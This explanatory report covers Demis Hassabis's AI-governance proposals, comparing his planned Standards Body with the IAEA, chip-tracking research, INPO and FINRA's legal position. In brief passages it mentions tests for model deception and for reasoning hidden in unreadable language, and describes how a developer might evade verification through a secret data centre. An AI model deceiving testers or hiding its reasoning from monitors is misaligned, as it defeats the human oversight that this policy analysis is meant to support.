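During the next year, Hassabis spoke more about common standards, which would require less of governments than a shared laboratory. He told Perrigo in April 2025 that the world needed standards for how companies build AI systems, what designs and goals they give those systems, and how people deploy and use them. Such standards would cover much more than the July 2026 plan, under which a model's goals would matter only if they affected its behaviour in tests.

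Hassabis was also becoming more open about the obstacles to international cooperation. At the South by Southwest festival in London in June 2025, he said that nothing would be meaningful without some form of international cooperation, but that it looked "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context", according to The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’* (2025). Geo News' *International agreement on AI ‘hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025) reported that he argued there for "smart, adaptable regulation". The July 2026 plan, which includes quarterly updates to its tests, fits that description better than a treaty would.

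On 20 January 2026 Hassabis and Amodei met again on stage in Davos. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), Hassabis called for an international understanding on minimum safety standards for deployment. He said a slightly slower pace might be good for society but would take "some coordination that is hard". The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, said a CERN-like organisation was "a million years from where we are".

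Hassabis had not entirely given up on the CERN idea. The blog New Savanna (2026) quotes another interview from that month, in which the interviewer asked whether he would advocate giving regulation and society time to catch up. He said he thought so, and described an international CERN where the best minds would complete the final steps together, perhaps with help from philosophers, social scientists and economists. But he now introduced the idea in the past tense: "It was always my dream".

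### The tests came before the Standards Body

The closest forerunner of the July plan is an interview on the podcast 20VC, *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026), released on 7 April. The host asked Hassabis what he would do for AI safety if he had a magic wand, and he called for an international body, "maybe similar to the Atomic Energy Agency" (transcript, *Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution*).

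Much of what this body would do reappears in the essay. Testers would use agreed benchmarks to look for undesirable properties, especially deception, and check that models did not write their reasoning in a language people cannot read. A model that passed would receive a certificate, which Hassabis compared to a kite mark, a British symbol of product quality. Businesses could then build on the model knowing it had certain safeguards.

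Hassabis had earlier wanted government-backed AI safety institutes, such as those in Britain and the United States, to do the technical work of testing models and feed into the international body. Other leading countries might set up their own institutes. When the host asked who should have the last word on whether a model was safe, Hassabis answered that "ultimately it's got to be government". Three months later he proposed giving the technical work to the Standards Body instead.

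These earlier remarks also help interpret the Wall Street Journal's report that Hassabis privately likened his proposed watchdog to the IAEA. When he mentioned the agency in public, he wanted an international organisation to monitor AI projects or check models against common standards. He may have meant the same in private, though by August his proposal began with an American body.

### The Stanford conversation

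Hassabis talks about CERN again in a conversation that Stanford University published on 18 June 2026, the day after the lunch in Évian (transcript by McDowell, 2026). He had recorded it in May, in the same week as Google's developer conference, so it does not show that he returned to the idea after asking the G7 for an American-led body.

Hassabis describes a CERN-like project as a missed opportunity. He says he would have preferred researchers to build AGI in something like CERN, checking one another's ideas and making sure they understood each step. AGI might have arrived ten years later, but society could have had some of the benefits before then, because the researchers could have split off specialised systems along the way, like his own AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Hassabis thinks chatbots ended this possibility by turning AI into a commercial product that companies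 could improve with engineering and money, which led them to race.

He then argues that the laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma, a point he leaves out of the essay. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, although all would be better off cooperating. A company that releases a model early gains an advantage over one that takes longer to make its model safe.

A CERN for AGI would stop companies from racing each other by putting them in one project. Under the Standards Body they would still compete, but they would gain less by rushing once testing became compulsory. This is a much smaller change to the industry, and a government could make it without asking Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over their research.

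At Stanford, Hassabis already believed that governments would have to be involved, but worried they would be too slow. He said a rule written two years earlier would be "ancient history" and would almost certainly address the wrong risks. He wanted light regulation that could change quickly, probably with advice from the leading laboratories because they see the newest models first. He promised to say more later in the year.

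### The July plan beside its predecessors

Hassabis seldom said who would join or pay for the bodies he called for earlier, so the last three columns of the table describe the real IPCC, CERN and IAEA. AI versions of them could have worked differently.

| Model | Task Hassabis had in mind | Members | Funder | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC (2023) | Assess the risks of AI, if it followed the real panel | Nearly all governments | Mostly governments | Publishes reports, but cannot give orders |
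| CERN (2023–26) | Bring researchers together for the final steps to AGI | Mostly European governments | Member governments | Runs its own laboratory, but does not regulate others |
| IAEA (2025–26) | Monitor AI projects and check models against international standards | Most governments | Member governments | Inspects nuclear material under agreements with governments |
| Standards Body (July 2026) | Test Frontier-class models before release | No member governments; a board that includes independent and open-source experts | Mostly the AI industry | Voluntary at first, then a required pass for the US market |

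The largest thing Hassabis dropped was joint research. The July plan would not bring rival laboratories into a common project, and its clause about coordinating a slowdown is the closest he comes to his earlier wish for a more careful approach to AGI. He also stopped making international agreement the starting point. He no longer includes civil society, which he had listed in February 2025 and again in April 2026, and mentions only technical experts and open-source representatives as board members. He leaves the rest of society to debate economics, values and the meaning of life after AGI, without a vote on whether a model is safe to release.

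Hassabis kept the technical core of his earlier proposals. He still wanted scientists to test models for deception, to replace old benchmarks and to arrive at standards that many countries share. In July he mostly added details of how the system would work. It would start in the US with industry funding, include a review of up to 30 days, and eventually have a rule that companies could not ignore without losing American customers. At Davos he had spoken of standards for deployment but had not said who could enforce them. The July plan would use access to the US market to enforce them on companies that sell there.

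### Why he began with the United States

The only reason Hassabis gives in the essay for no longer wanting to begin with an international body is the country's economic and technical position.

The usual explanation is that he thought global agreement was out of reach. The leadership scholar Barbara Kellerman, in *AI*, infers that he preferred starting in one country to not starting at all. She cites no statement in which he says so, but his earlier remarks make this very plausible. In the April interview he called the international system "very fragmented" and said people would have to do their best and at least agree on minimum standards. Even then, he insisted the standards had to be international because AI systems cross borders.

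He was also in more of a hurry. In April 2025 he had told Perrigo that AGI was perhaps five to ten years away. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* reported that by May 2026 he broadly expected it around 2030 and thought 2029 was possible. He called Mythos a "warning shot across the bow" and welcomed Washington's new interest in testing models as a chance to "strike while the iron is hot". He wanted the new organisation to open by the end of the year, which left little time to negotiate a treaty first.

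The US administration also seemed receptive. Hassabis told Axios in July that he was hearing very positive noises from it and that the heads of the other major laboratories agreed with him at a high level. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* reported that he had been briefing the administration, rival companies and European officials for months. He may therefore have started work on the American plan before the June order against Anthropic's models, and perhaps while he was still publicly describing an international body.

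His employer's interests may also explain the change. Google had published a similar proposal in June, and a testing body would disrupt its business far less than a shared international laboratory would. But Hassabis had argued for a CERN for AGI for years while working at Google, so the company's interests cannot explain everything he said.

Hassabis has not answered the objection he raised in February 2025, that nations would compete unless the rules were international. An American body would leave China and other countries free to carry on. The problem is greatest for the slowdown clause. Hassabis refused to sign a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, saying a pause would be useless unless the whole world stopped, including China. A slowdown among the Frontier Labs would face the same objection unless Chinese companies joined.

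## How does the IAEA work, and how much of it does the plan copy?

The plan copies little from the IAEA beyond the idea that outside specialists should examine a dangerous technology. The IAEA is intergovernmental and funded by its member states, while the Standards Body would start as a US body funded mostly by companies. The comparison is still useful because the IAEA has spent nearly seventy years working out how to check on someone who may be hiding something, which Hassabis barely discusses.

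### An agency that belongs to governments

The IAEA was founded in 1957. Its Statute requires it to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. Only states can join. Each has one vote in the General Conference, which meets every year and approves the budget, while a 35-member Board of Governors carries out most of the agency's functions. The Statute reserves some board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, but the Conference elects the majority. Staff may not take instructions from anyone outside the agency, and they must not disclose industrial secrets they learn at work.

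In 2014 the IAEA spent €131 million of its €341.6 million regular budget on safeguards, according to an agency factsheet (IAEA, 2015). Safeguards are the checks meant to show that nuclear material stays out of weapons.

For most countries, the duty to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, not from IAEA membership. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on access to AI models, describes the treaty as a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that comply with safeguards.

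Each country without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement covering all its nuclear material. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2020), explains that the IAEA must then verify that the country's declarations are correct and complete, meaning that the listed material is really there and nothing has been left out. Completeness is much harder to check because inspectors have to look for things nobody has told them about. Many countries have therefore also accepted an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. With both agreements in force, the IAEA can try to reach its "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. The EU's diplomatic service, EEAS, noted in 2026 that the agency had reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63.

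The five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) face much lighter checks. They offer some facilities voluntarily, and the IAEA selects some of these and reports only on the material in them. The countries' agreements also allow them to withdraw that material from safeguards. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would have the least power over the United States and China, where companies build most of the models it would want to inspect.

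### One inspection, from the declaration to the Security Council

The cycle begins with the state's own accounts of its nuclear material. In 2014, states sent the IAEA almost a million accounting entries. The agency then notifies the state before inspectors arrive. For routine inspections, it must give at least 24 hours' notice in some cases and a week in others, according to Nuclear Policy 101 (2025).

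At the site, inspectors count and measure items such as fuel rods or containers of uranium powder, and compare the results with the declaration and the operator's records (Nuclear Engineering International). They also check seals and cameras that earlier teams installed, and collect samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work. The agency carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024 (IAEA, 2025).

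Suppose a state declares 100 containers, each holding 2 kg of plutonium, and inspectors find only 96. The missing 8 kg is what the IAEA calls a significant quantity, roughly the amount a country would need for one nuclear weapon. For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”*, notes that people commonly take the term to mean enough for a bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, as it reminded Iran in a letter (IAEA, 2025).

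Some critics think these quantities are far too large. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed dividing them by about eight, to about 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. But both sides measure the threshold in kilograms, and the physics of a bomb doesn't change. AI has no comparable quantity, because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, and the amount keeps falling.

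If the figures do not match, the agency first asks the state to explain, because the cause could be a measurement error or a clerical mistake. If inspectors conclude that the state has broken its agreement, they report to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. Under the IAEA's Statute, the board must call on the state to fix the breach and must report it to all members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The board can also suspend the agency's help to the state. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. An older IAEA booklet lists the agency's lack of enforcement powers among the limits of safeguards.

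### What happened with Iran and North Korea

Iran's case shows what the agency can do without such powers. In April 2021, IAEA inspectors verified that Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, well above the 5% used for energy and close to the 90% used in weapons, according to Georgia Tech. The agency was also investigating traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. In June 2025, the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement but put off its formal report to the Security Council, according to a UK government statement (2025).

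That same month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Inspectors later returned to many of the undamaged facilities, the IAEA (2025) reported in November, but not to the bombed ones. The agency therefore cannot verify what happened to the uranium enriched to 60%, which it had estimated at 440.9 kg just before the attacks. At that level of enrichment, the stock would contain about

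440.9 × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235,

or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The agency's goal is to notice within a month if one goes missing.

The board finally reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The report did not itself impose new sanctions, and Russia and China, which had voted against it, could veto any the Council proposed. Older UN measures had already returned through a separate process. Kitsell (2025), Britain's ambassador to the IAEA, noted that the Council had reimposed six earlier resolutions.

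None of this had restored access by November 2026. Iran had still not let inspectors into an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran told the agency that talks about monitoring could not proceed while Iran was under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). The United States, one of the two countries that had bombed the sites, joined Britain, France and Germany in accusing Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

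In the 1990s the IAEA found discrepancies in North Korea's nuclear declarations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites this success as a reason to copy the agency's methods for AI. But the NPT lets any country leave with 90 days' notice. North Korea left in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates the IAEA high on accountability and lower on its ability to correct what it finds. That seems fair, because the agency has been good at detecting problems, at least where inspectors can get in, but fixing them depends on governments that often disagree. Fifteen months passed between the board's finding against Iran and its report to the Security Council. A delay like that would matter even more for AI, because a company can replace its best model several times in that period.

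### The Standards Body beside the IAEA

| Feature | IAEA | Standards Body |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | States | Companies and other organisations with Frontier-class models, under US federal oversight |
| Who pays | Member states | Mostly the AI industry |
| What specialists inspect | Nuclear material and the places that hold it | What a model can do and how it behaves |
| When | Repeatedly, for as long as the material is under safeguards | Up to 30 days before release, with later work on critical flaws |
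| How they look for hidden activity | Environmental samples, satellite images and, under the Additional Protocol, wider access | Hassabis proposes no method |
| What follows a failure | A report to the board and the Security Council, which may or may not act | Nothing binding at first, but later no release in the US market |

The Standards Body would have one clear advantage over the IAEA, which cannot close a reactor in any country. Once testing became compulsory, the US government could keep a model that failed off the American market without asking other countries to vote. A national regulator can be stricter than an international one because a state's courts and police can enforce its decisions, though its authority ends at the border.

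The plan is weaker on completeness, because its reviews would miss models that a company uses only internally. The IAEA had a similar gap in its early decades, when it concentrated on declared material. It changed its methods after discovering that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme.

The essay resembles the IAEA's Statute in one line, where Hassabis hopes that an international consensus would manage the worst risks "while ensuring everyone has access to" the opportunities of AI. Under the NPT, countries could get nuclear technology in exchange for accepting inspections. Hassabis does not say what a country would receive for accepting the American body's standards, or what it would lose by refusing.

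### Research on an "IAEA for AI"

The idea of an IAEA for AI became popular in mid-2023, when academics, companies, the Pope, the UN Secretary-General and Sam Altman of OpenAI all suggested something like it. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, admits that nobody had a substantive proposal at the time, and critics attacked the suggestion.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that most analyses of an IAEA for AI stressed its limits. These researchers pointed to the agency's trouble with enforcement and said that software is harder to monitor than uranium. They also thought that AI changes faster than institutions can respond, that private companies play a much larger part in it, and that governments do not agree about the danger as they did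 after Hiroshima. Hatz still thinks the comparison is worth making, partly because it is useful to learn why a policy that worked for nuclear material would fail for AI.

Belfield nevertheless defends the idea and answers three of the objections. The first is that governments do not agree about the risks, and he replies that tests of new models will supply the evidence. The reaction to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 partly supports him, since the model led an administration that disliked regulation to begin testing, but it did not produce an agreement between Washington and Beijing. The second objection is that software is intangible, and he replies that training a leading model takes expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors can see. The third is that the IAEA has failed, which he rejects because most assessments credit it with building agreement on safeguards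 and detecting violations.

Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. He would build it up slowly, with national institutes first testing models and comparing methods, governments then agreeing on common standards, and inspectors eventually visiting data centres. He points out that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. This is the best precedent for Hassabis's decision to start with one country and a limited set of tests. But the early IAEA already had many member governments, which could expand its powers together, while an American body would have to persuade other countries to adopt rules they had not helped write.

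The failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan also counts against starting with one country. In that plan, the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Hatz cites research by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could see a "US-initiated" AI standard similarly.

Belfield's replies do not fully answer Rost's objection that a model's abilities are harder to verify than nuclear equipment. An inspector can count centrifuges without being able to build one. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they cannot prove that it lacks one, and the task gets harder as models become more capable than their testers. An IAEA for AI would therefore need to count something other than abilities.

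### Chips in place of uranium

Most researchers who want to keep the analogy suggest counting AI chips, the specialised processors that developers use to train and run large models. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while nuclear goods under export controls each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. He would let countries import the best chips only if the new agency had certified their rules for AI, which would give them a reason to accept inspections.

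Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into three jobs: following new chips from the factory, monitoring known data centres, and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain possible because few factories make the chips and inspectors could, as a last resort, cut the power to a known site. They are much less confident about finding hidden sites. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that perhaps a million would remain untraced.

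Satellites can help find large sites. A data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws around 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One with the power of 1,000 H100s looks much like a hospital or supermarket from above, and one with the power of 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, an automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. These results apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that even facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if deliberately concealed.

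A rough calculation shows why this size matters. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run might use 40% of that. For 10,000 chips to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Google suggests as a starting point, they would need about

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or a little over nine months. A thousand chips would take almost eight years, so in practice a small hidden site could not train a model of that size. But if better methods let developers reach the same abilities with a tenth of the computation, the thousand chips could do it in nine months too. Inspectors would then have to look for sites that satellites cannot tell from supermarkets.

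The IAEA's two questions carry over well to data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts from them to examine whether a country's declarations about its computing are correct and complete. To check correctness, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. If inspectors later asked what the chips had been doing, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. This is similar to comparing fuel rods with an operator's records, and like that method it cannot find an undeclared site.

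*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a developer could cheat by doing forbidden research in a small secret data centre, then using what it learned in a large training run at a site that inspectors watch. To catch this, inspectors would have to review training methods as well as count chips.

Governments could try some of these ideas without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) assesses ways of checking that exported chips have not been diverted. One is to ask a buyer to send back randomly chosen chips at short notice. Another is inspectors' visits, which are established but invasive. The paper also suggests that experience with export controls could prepare governments for broader agreements on AI.

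### Why copied weights weaken the analogy

An inspector can notice stolen plutonium because it is missing from the store, but a thief who copies a model's weights, or parameters, leaves the originals in place. A model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Hatz notes that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine hardware-based controls.

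Defenders of the analogy can answer that somebody has to train the model first, which takes many chips, so inspectors should concentrate on training. Belfield also stresses that running a model on a large scale requires advanced chips. Someone with stolen weights therefore could not easily run a million copies. This reply works well when the danger comes from a government or company using AI on a huge scale, but it helps less against a criminal who needs only one copy to find a flaw in a bank's software. Chip inspections also come too late for a model whose weights are already public.

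Chip inspections could reveal that someone was building a powerful model, and tests could help decide whether it was safe to release. Hassabis proposes only the tests, and he wants to stop using training computation as a threshold, although it is the closest thing AI has to the IAEA's "significant quantity". That makes sense for an American body dealing with companies that want to sell their products openly. To work like the IAEA, though, the body would also have to know where the chips are.

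### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in the United States is a closer precedent for Hassabis's proposal than the IAEA. American nuclear companies founded it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979. The companies fund it, and it sends teams that include staff from other power stations to review how each plant operates. According to *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report on reactions to Hassabis's essay, the chief information officer of a firm called Acceligence considers INPO a better precedent than FINRA. He argues that self-regulation has a good chance of working when companies face a shared risk of catastrophe.

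INPO resembles the Standards Body in its funding and American membership. INPO's reviewers also look at how people run a plant from day to day, which Hassabis's tests would largely miss. At an AI company, that might mean checking who can copy the weights or what staff do when a model behaves strangely during training.

But nuclear companies had strong reasons to help one another. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and a utility in Ohio lost few customers by teaching one in Georgia to run its reactors more safely. AI companies sell to the same customers and guard their methods, so Anthropic would probably not welcome reviewers from OpenAI. INPO has also always worked alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that licenses the plants and can shut them down. The US had no equivalent regulator for AI when Hassabis wrote his essay.

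## How does FINRA work, and could an AI version have legal force?

FINRA can punish brokers because federal law requires nearly all of them to join it and lets the SEC overrule its decisions. A Standards Body could copy FINRA's industry funding straight away, but it could not compel AI companies to comply unless Congress passed a new law. Judges disagree about how much power a private body like FINRA may have.

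### How FINRA got its powers

American brokers began regulating themselves in the 1790s, when they set up private exchanges with rules for members. After the Wall Street crash, Congress created the SEC in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, but left most of the regulating to the exchanges. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended the arrangement to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, who formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) a year later. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun behind the door, "loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use", and hope never to need it.

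Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, quotes Douglas in a Cato Institute article to show how far the government later moved from that position. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC power to approve or review many more of the self-regulators' rules and penalties. In 1983 it required brokers to join a registered association, according to *FINRA Under Fire*, a survey of court challenges to FINRA by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA, which oversees more than 3,200 firms.

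FINRA is a private non-profit corporation. The government does not fund it or choose its leaders. But membership is hardly voluntary, because a firm that leaves FINRA has to give up most of the securities business.

### One rule, from draft to enforcement

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires firms to supervise their staff. FINRA published a draft for comment in May 2008. It then had to file the rule with the SEC, which publishes each proposal, invites more comments and approves it if it is consistent with the Exchange Act. FINRA withdrew its first filing in 2011 and filed a new version in 2013. The SEC approved that version in December 2013, and it took effect a year later.

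Most rules take less time than this one, which replaced parts of two older rulebooks. The Exchange Act normally gives the SEC 45 days from publication to decide on a proposed rule, or up to 240 days if it opens formal proceedings. Some routine changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

Once the SEC has approved a rule, FINRA can enforce it. FINRA's *Order Denying Respondent's Motion to Dismiss on Constitutional Grounds* (2026) comes from a case in which its enforcement department accused a man of violating Rule 3110 by failing to supervise his firm's cash management business. A FINRA hearing officer hears such cases, usually with two people from the industry. The panel can fine or suspend people, or bar them from working for any member firm. The accused can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC and finally to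 a federal appeals court.

FINRA needs the SEC's permission even to change its own board. Under its current bylaws, public governors outnumber industry governors. This structure dates from a 1996 case in which the SEC found that NASD had failed to police the Nasdaq market properly. On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked to give the industry a majority of one or two seats instead, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The SEC published the request on 10 November and can legally take until July 2027 to decide.

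These procedures would suit AI tests badly. Hassabis wants to update the tests perhaps every quarter, but a 240-day review lasts nearly eight months, so the body could have two newer versions waiting while the agency considered the first. The SEC also publishes what it is asked to approve, but held-out tests have to stay secret. A law could avoid both problems by making the agency approve the subjects, the scoring method and the passing standard, and letting the body change individual questions itself.

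### What an AI body would lack

| Power | FINRA | An AI body without a new law |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join. | Companies join and leave as they like. |
| Supervision | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties. | An agency can advise the body or sign agreements with it, but cannot make its rules binding on everyone. |
| Penalties | FINRA can fine, suspend or expel members. | The body can impose only what companies have accepted by contract. |
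| Access to the market | A firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business. | A company can release a model that has failed. |

Existing law could still give a voluntary body some force. Companies could agree by contract to pay a penalty for releasing an untested model. The Federal Trade Commission could pursue a company that advertised its models as tested and then skipped the tests, because deceiving customers is already illegal. Federal agencies could also refuse to buy models that had not passed the tests. But a company that signed no contract, made no claims about testing and had no government customers could ignore all of this. The export controls that the government used against Anthropic in June are more forceful, but they would be a clumsy way to decide what Americans may buy.

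Hassabis also wants the watchdog to test AI models before release, a power that FINRA does not normally use. FINRA decides who may work as a broker and how brokers must behave, but it does not test every share before investors can buy it. The Food and Drug Administration is a closer match because it approves medicines before they go on sale, but it is a government agency.

The SEC is one of several federal agencies that supervise self-regulatory organisations. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises the National Futures Association, and the Federal Trade Commission supervises a private regulator of horse racing. Congress gave those two agencies their powers through laws that each cover one industry. Kahn therefore overstates the SEC's position in describing it as the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to such organisations and oversee them. If it were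 the only one, it would be an obvious home for an AI version.

The SEC's authority covers exchanges, associations of brokers and similar bodies in the securities markets, and AI companies are not brokers or sellers of securities when they release models. The SEC can make a listed company tell investors about serious risks, but it could not use that power to stop the company from releasing a dangerous model. The SEC's experience reviewing a private regulator's rules would be useful, but it would have to hire people who could judge a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons.

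The Washington Examiner article suggests the Commerce Department as supervisor, with help from CAISI and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Commerce seems a better choice than the SEC, because it already tests models and could copy the SEC's procedures more easily than the SEC could build a testing laboratory. Congress would have to give either agency the authority.

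### The Alpine case and the limits on private power

The private nondelegation doctrine limits how much of the government's power Congress can give to private parties. In a 1940 case about coal prices, the Supreme Court allowed a private body to help run a federal programme because it worked under an agency with "authority and surveillance" over it. Courts have since used this test to uphold FINRA and its predecessor many times. The test does not specify how much supervision is enough or when the agency has to step in.

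The most important recent case on those questions concerns Alpine Securities, a Salt Lake City brokerage. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and charged unfair prices. It ordered the firm to stop, pay more than $2.3 million in restitution and leave the industry. Alpine appealed within FINRA and also sued, arguing that FINRA was unconstitutional. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, FINRA decided in April 2023 that Alpine had broken the order more than 35,000 times, and began a faster proceeding to expel it.

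An expulsion under that faster procedure would have taken effect before the SEC could review it. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, held that this was probably unconstitutional and stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision. One of the three judges, Justin Walker, would have halted the whole proceeding. The majority left FINRA's other powers in place. FINRA changed its rules so that the SEC reviews such an expulsion before it takes effect.

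Alpine asked the Supreme Court to consider its broader objections. The Justice Department opposed the request, calling the case an "especially poor vehicle for review" at that stage, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025), and the justices declined to hear the case. On 23 April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell, of the federal trial court in Washington, dismissed Alpine's lawsuit, holding that FINRA is a private body subordinate to the SEC "at every turn". She ruled that Alpine must take its demand for a jury trial directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reported that the firm would appeal again.

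In the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan, failing a test would immediately keep a model off the market. If a private body could block a model on its own, the developer could cite the 2024 Alpine ruling to argue that a government agency must review the decision before it takes effect. The body could respond that blocking one model is much milder than expelling a company from its industry. A court might accept that argument for a minor product, but a laboratory's best model can represent billions of dollars and much of its business.

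Congress could avoid the dispute by having the Standards Body recommend a refusal and the supervising agency make the decision. In the hypothetical calendar for Alder 4, the body would then have to finish by about day 25 to leave the agency five days. The agency would need enough technical staff to evaluate the recommendation independently, because judges may not count approval without review as supervision.

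Speed would matter in later appeals as well. FINRA filed its original complaint against Alpine in 2019, and its internal appeal council upheld the expulsion in March 2025. In May 2026 FINRA still listed Alpine's appeal to the SEC as pending.

### If the body is part of the government

Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the pro-business Washington Legal Foundation, argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA's officials do the work of government officers without being appointed as the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires. The clause requires the president to nominate senior officers and the Senate to confirm them, with simpler methods for junior ones. Morgan concludes that a FINRA for AI would be impossible for the same reason.

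His conclusion is too strong for the current case law. Howell rejected the same argument because FINRA is private, and FINRA's hearing officers cite other courts that agree with her. The D.C. Circuit may yet side with Morgan in *Kielczewski v. SEC*, but it had not scheduled a hearing when Andrews and Morgan filed the *Brief of Washington Legal Foundation as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner and Vacatur* in July 2026.

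An AI body could run into the Appointments Clause more easily than FINRA does. Under a 1995 Supreme Court ruling about Amtrak, the national passenger railway, a corporation counts as part of the government if the government created it by a special law for public purposes and keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. FINRA meets neither condition. If Congress created the Standards Body by statute and let the president choose most of the board to keep AI companies from controlling it, the body would probably count as part of the government, and its officials would have to be appointed as the clause requires. Hassabis wants independent members to hold a majority but does not say who would choose them, which could affect which parts of the Constitution apply.

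Penalties could also raise legal problems. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks a fine. Two years later, a brokerage owner who had never registered with FINRA argued that he had the same right in a FINRA case. The Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled against him because he had not raised the point with the SEC first, but the majority wrote that he "may well have been entitled" to a jury, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026).

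One of the judges also asked whether Congress may make people give up a jury trial as a condition of working in an industry. Brokers once joined their exchanges by choice, but since 1983 they have had to accept FINRA's procedures or leave the business. Hassabis's plan would go through the same change when testing became compulsory. AI companies would then have to pass the tests before they could sell anything, so they could object that they never agreed to them, an objection that would be hard to make while testing was voluntary. A law would be legally safer if it left the ordinary courts to impose fines for offences such as lying to testers.

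FINRA has won most of these cases, and a similar AI body would probably survive if a federal agency made the final decisions. But the Supreme Court has not ruled on the central questions, and judges are becoming more sceptical of related bodies. In January 2026 an appeals court seemed open to Alpine's argument that the SEC does too little to supervise private clearing organisations, which complete trades after buyers and sellers have agreed on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Broker Alpine Fights SEC, Clearing Groups Over Rule Oversight* (2026).

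### Frazier's smaller FINRAs

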